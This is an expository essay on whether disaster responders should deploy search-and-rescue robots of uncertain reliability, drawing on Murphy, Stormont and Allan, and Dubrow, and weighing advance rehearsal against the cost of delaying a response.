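The first argument for refusing to use a robot is how often robots fail. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson write in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (2004) that reliability "must be guaranteed" before robots work in hazardous areas such as minefields or nuclear waste sites. According to Stormont and Allan, Murphy concluded in 2007 that search and rescue robots were not reliable enough for rescuers to use in the field. A robot that doesn't succeed still takes up operators' time and attention. At the World Trade Center, rescuers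 walked away several times when a robot took too long to start, and the robot teams learned to have one sending pictures within two minutes. Murphy told *Emergency Management* that her team sometimes advises against using a robot because responders can't risk making a disaster worse.

But refusing to use robots can also keep them unreliable. Stormont and Allan describe a cycle in which rescuers don't use robots because they don't trust them, and never come to trust them because they don't use them. The nuclear industry had built robots after earlier accidents, but these had stood idle for decades, so nobody at Fukushima was expert in using them. In 2025 Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that "at some point, you've just got to start using" ground robots. She said that after 2001 people had wanted standards for the robots before using them, and were still working on those standards.

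Stormont and Allan see robots as a way to manage risk to human rescuers, and accept that some robots won't come back. They built a simple computer model of firefighting to explore how trust affects the use of robots. In the model, human firefighters call for robots when they can't keep up with the fires and stop when the situation improves. The model doesn't show whether the robots help, because it has no version in which people fight the fires alone. Stormont and Allan plan to add one. A fire chief judging a real robot would need the same comparison.

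Waiting for a proven robot can also delay a community's recovery. Dubrow (2015), in *Five lessons from Hurricane Katrina emergency robot deployments*, reports Murphy's estimate that responding one day faster can shorten recovery by 1,000 days, though that ratio can't hold for each additional day saved.

The two positions conflict less once the consequences of failure are clear. If a failed robot would leave no one worse off, insisting on rehearsal gives up a possible rescue for no benefit. Over a lava field, as Murphy points out, losing a drone matters little compared with evacuating people safely. If failure could block the passage or send the crew away, rehearsal is worth insisting on. In the example with a 57% threshold, six successes in a row would be enough for 95% confidence that the robot's success rate is above the threshold, provided the rehearsals used similar rubble.

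Few fire services have time for even six rehearsals during a disaster, so most practice has to happen beforehand. Services that use robots at ordinary fires and chemical spills get some of this practice through their routine work. Their crews also learn how to repair the robots and which ones can't drive over carpet.
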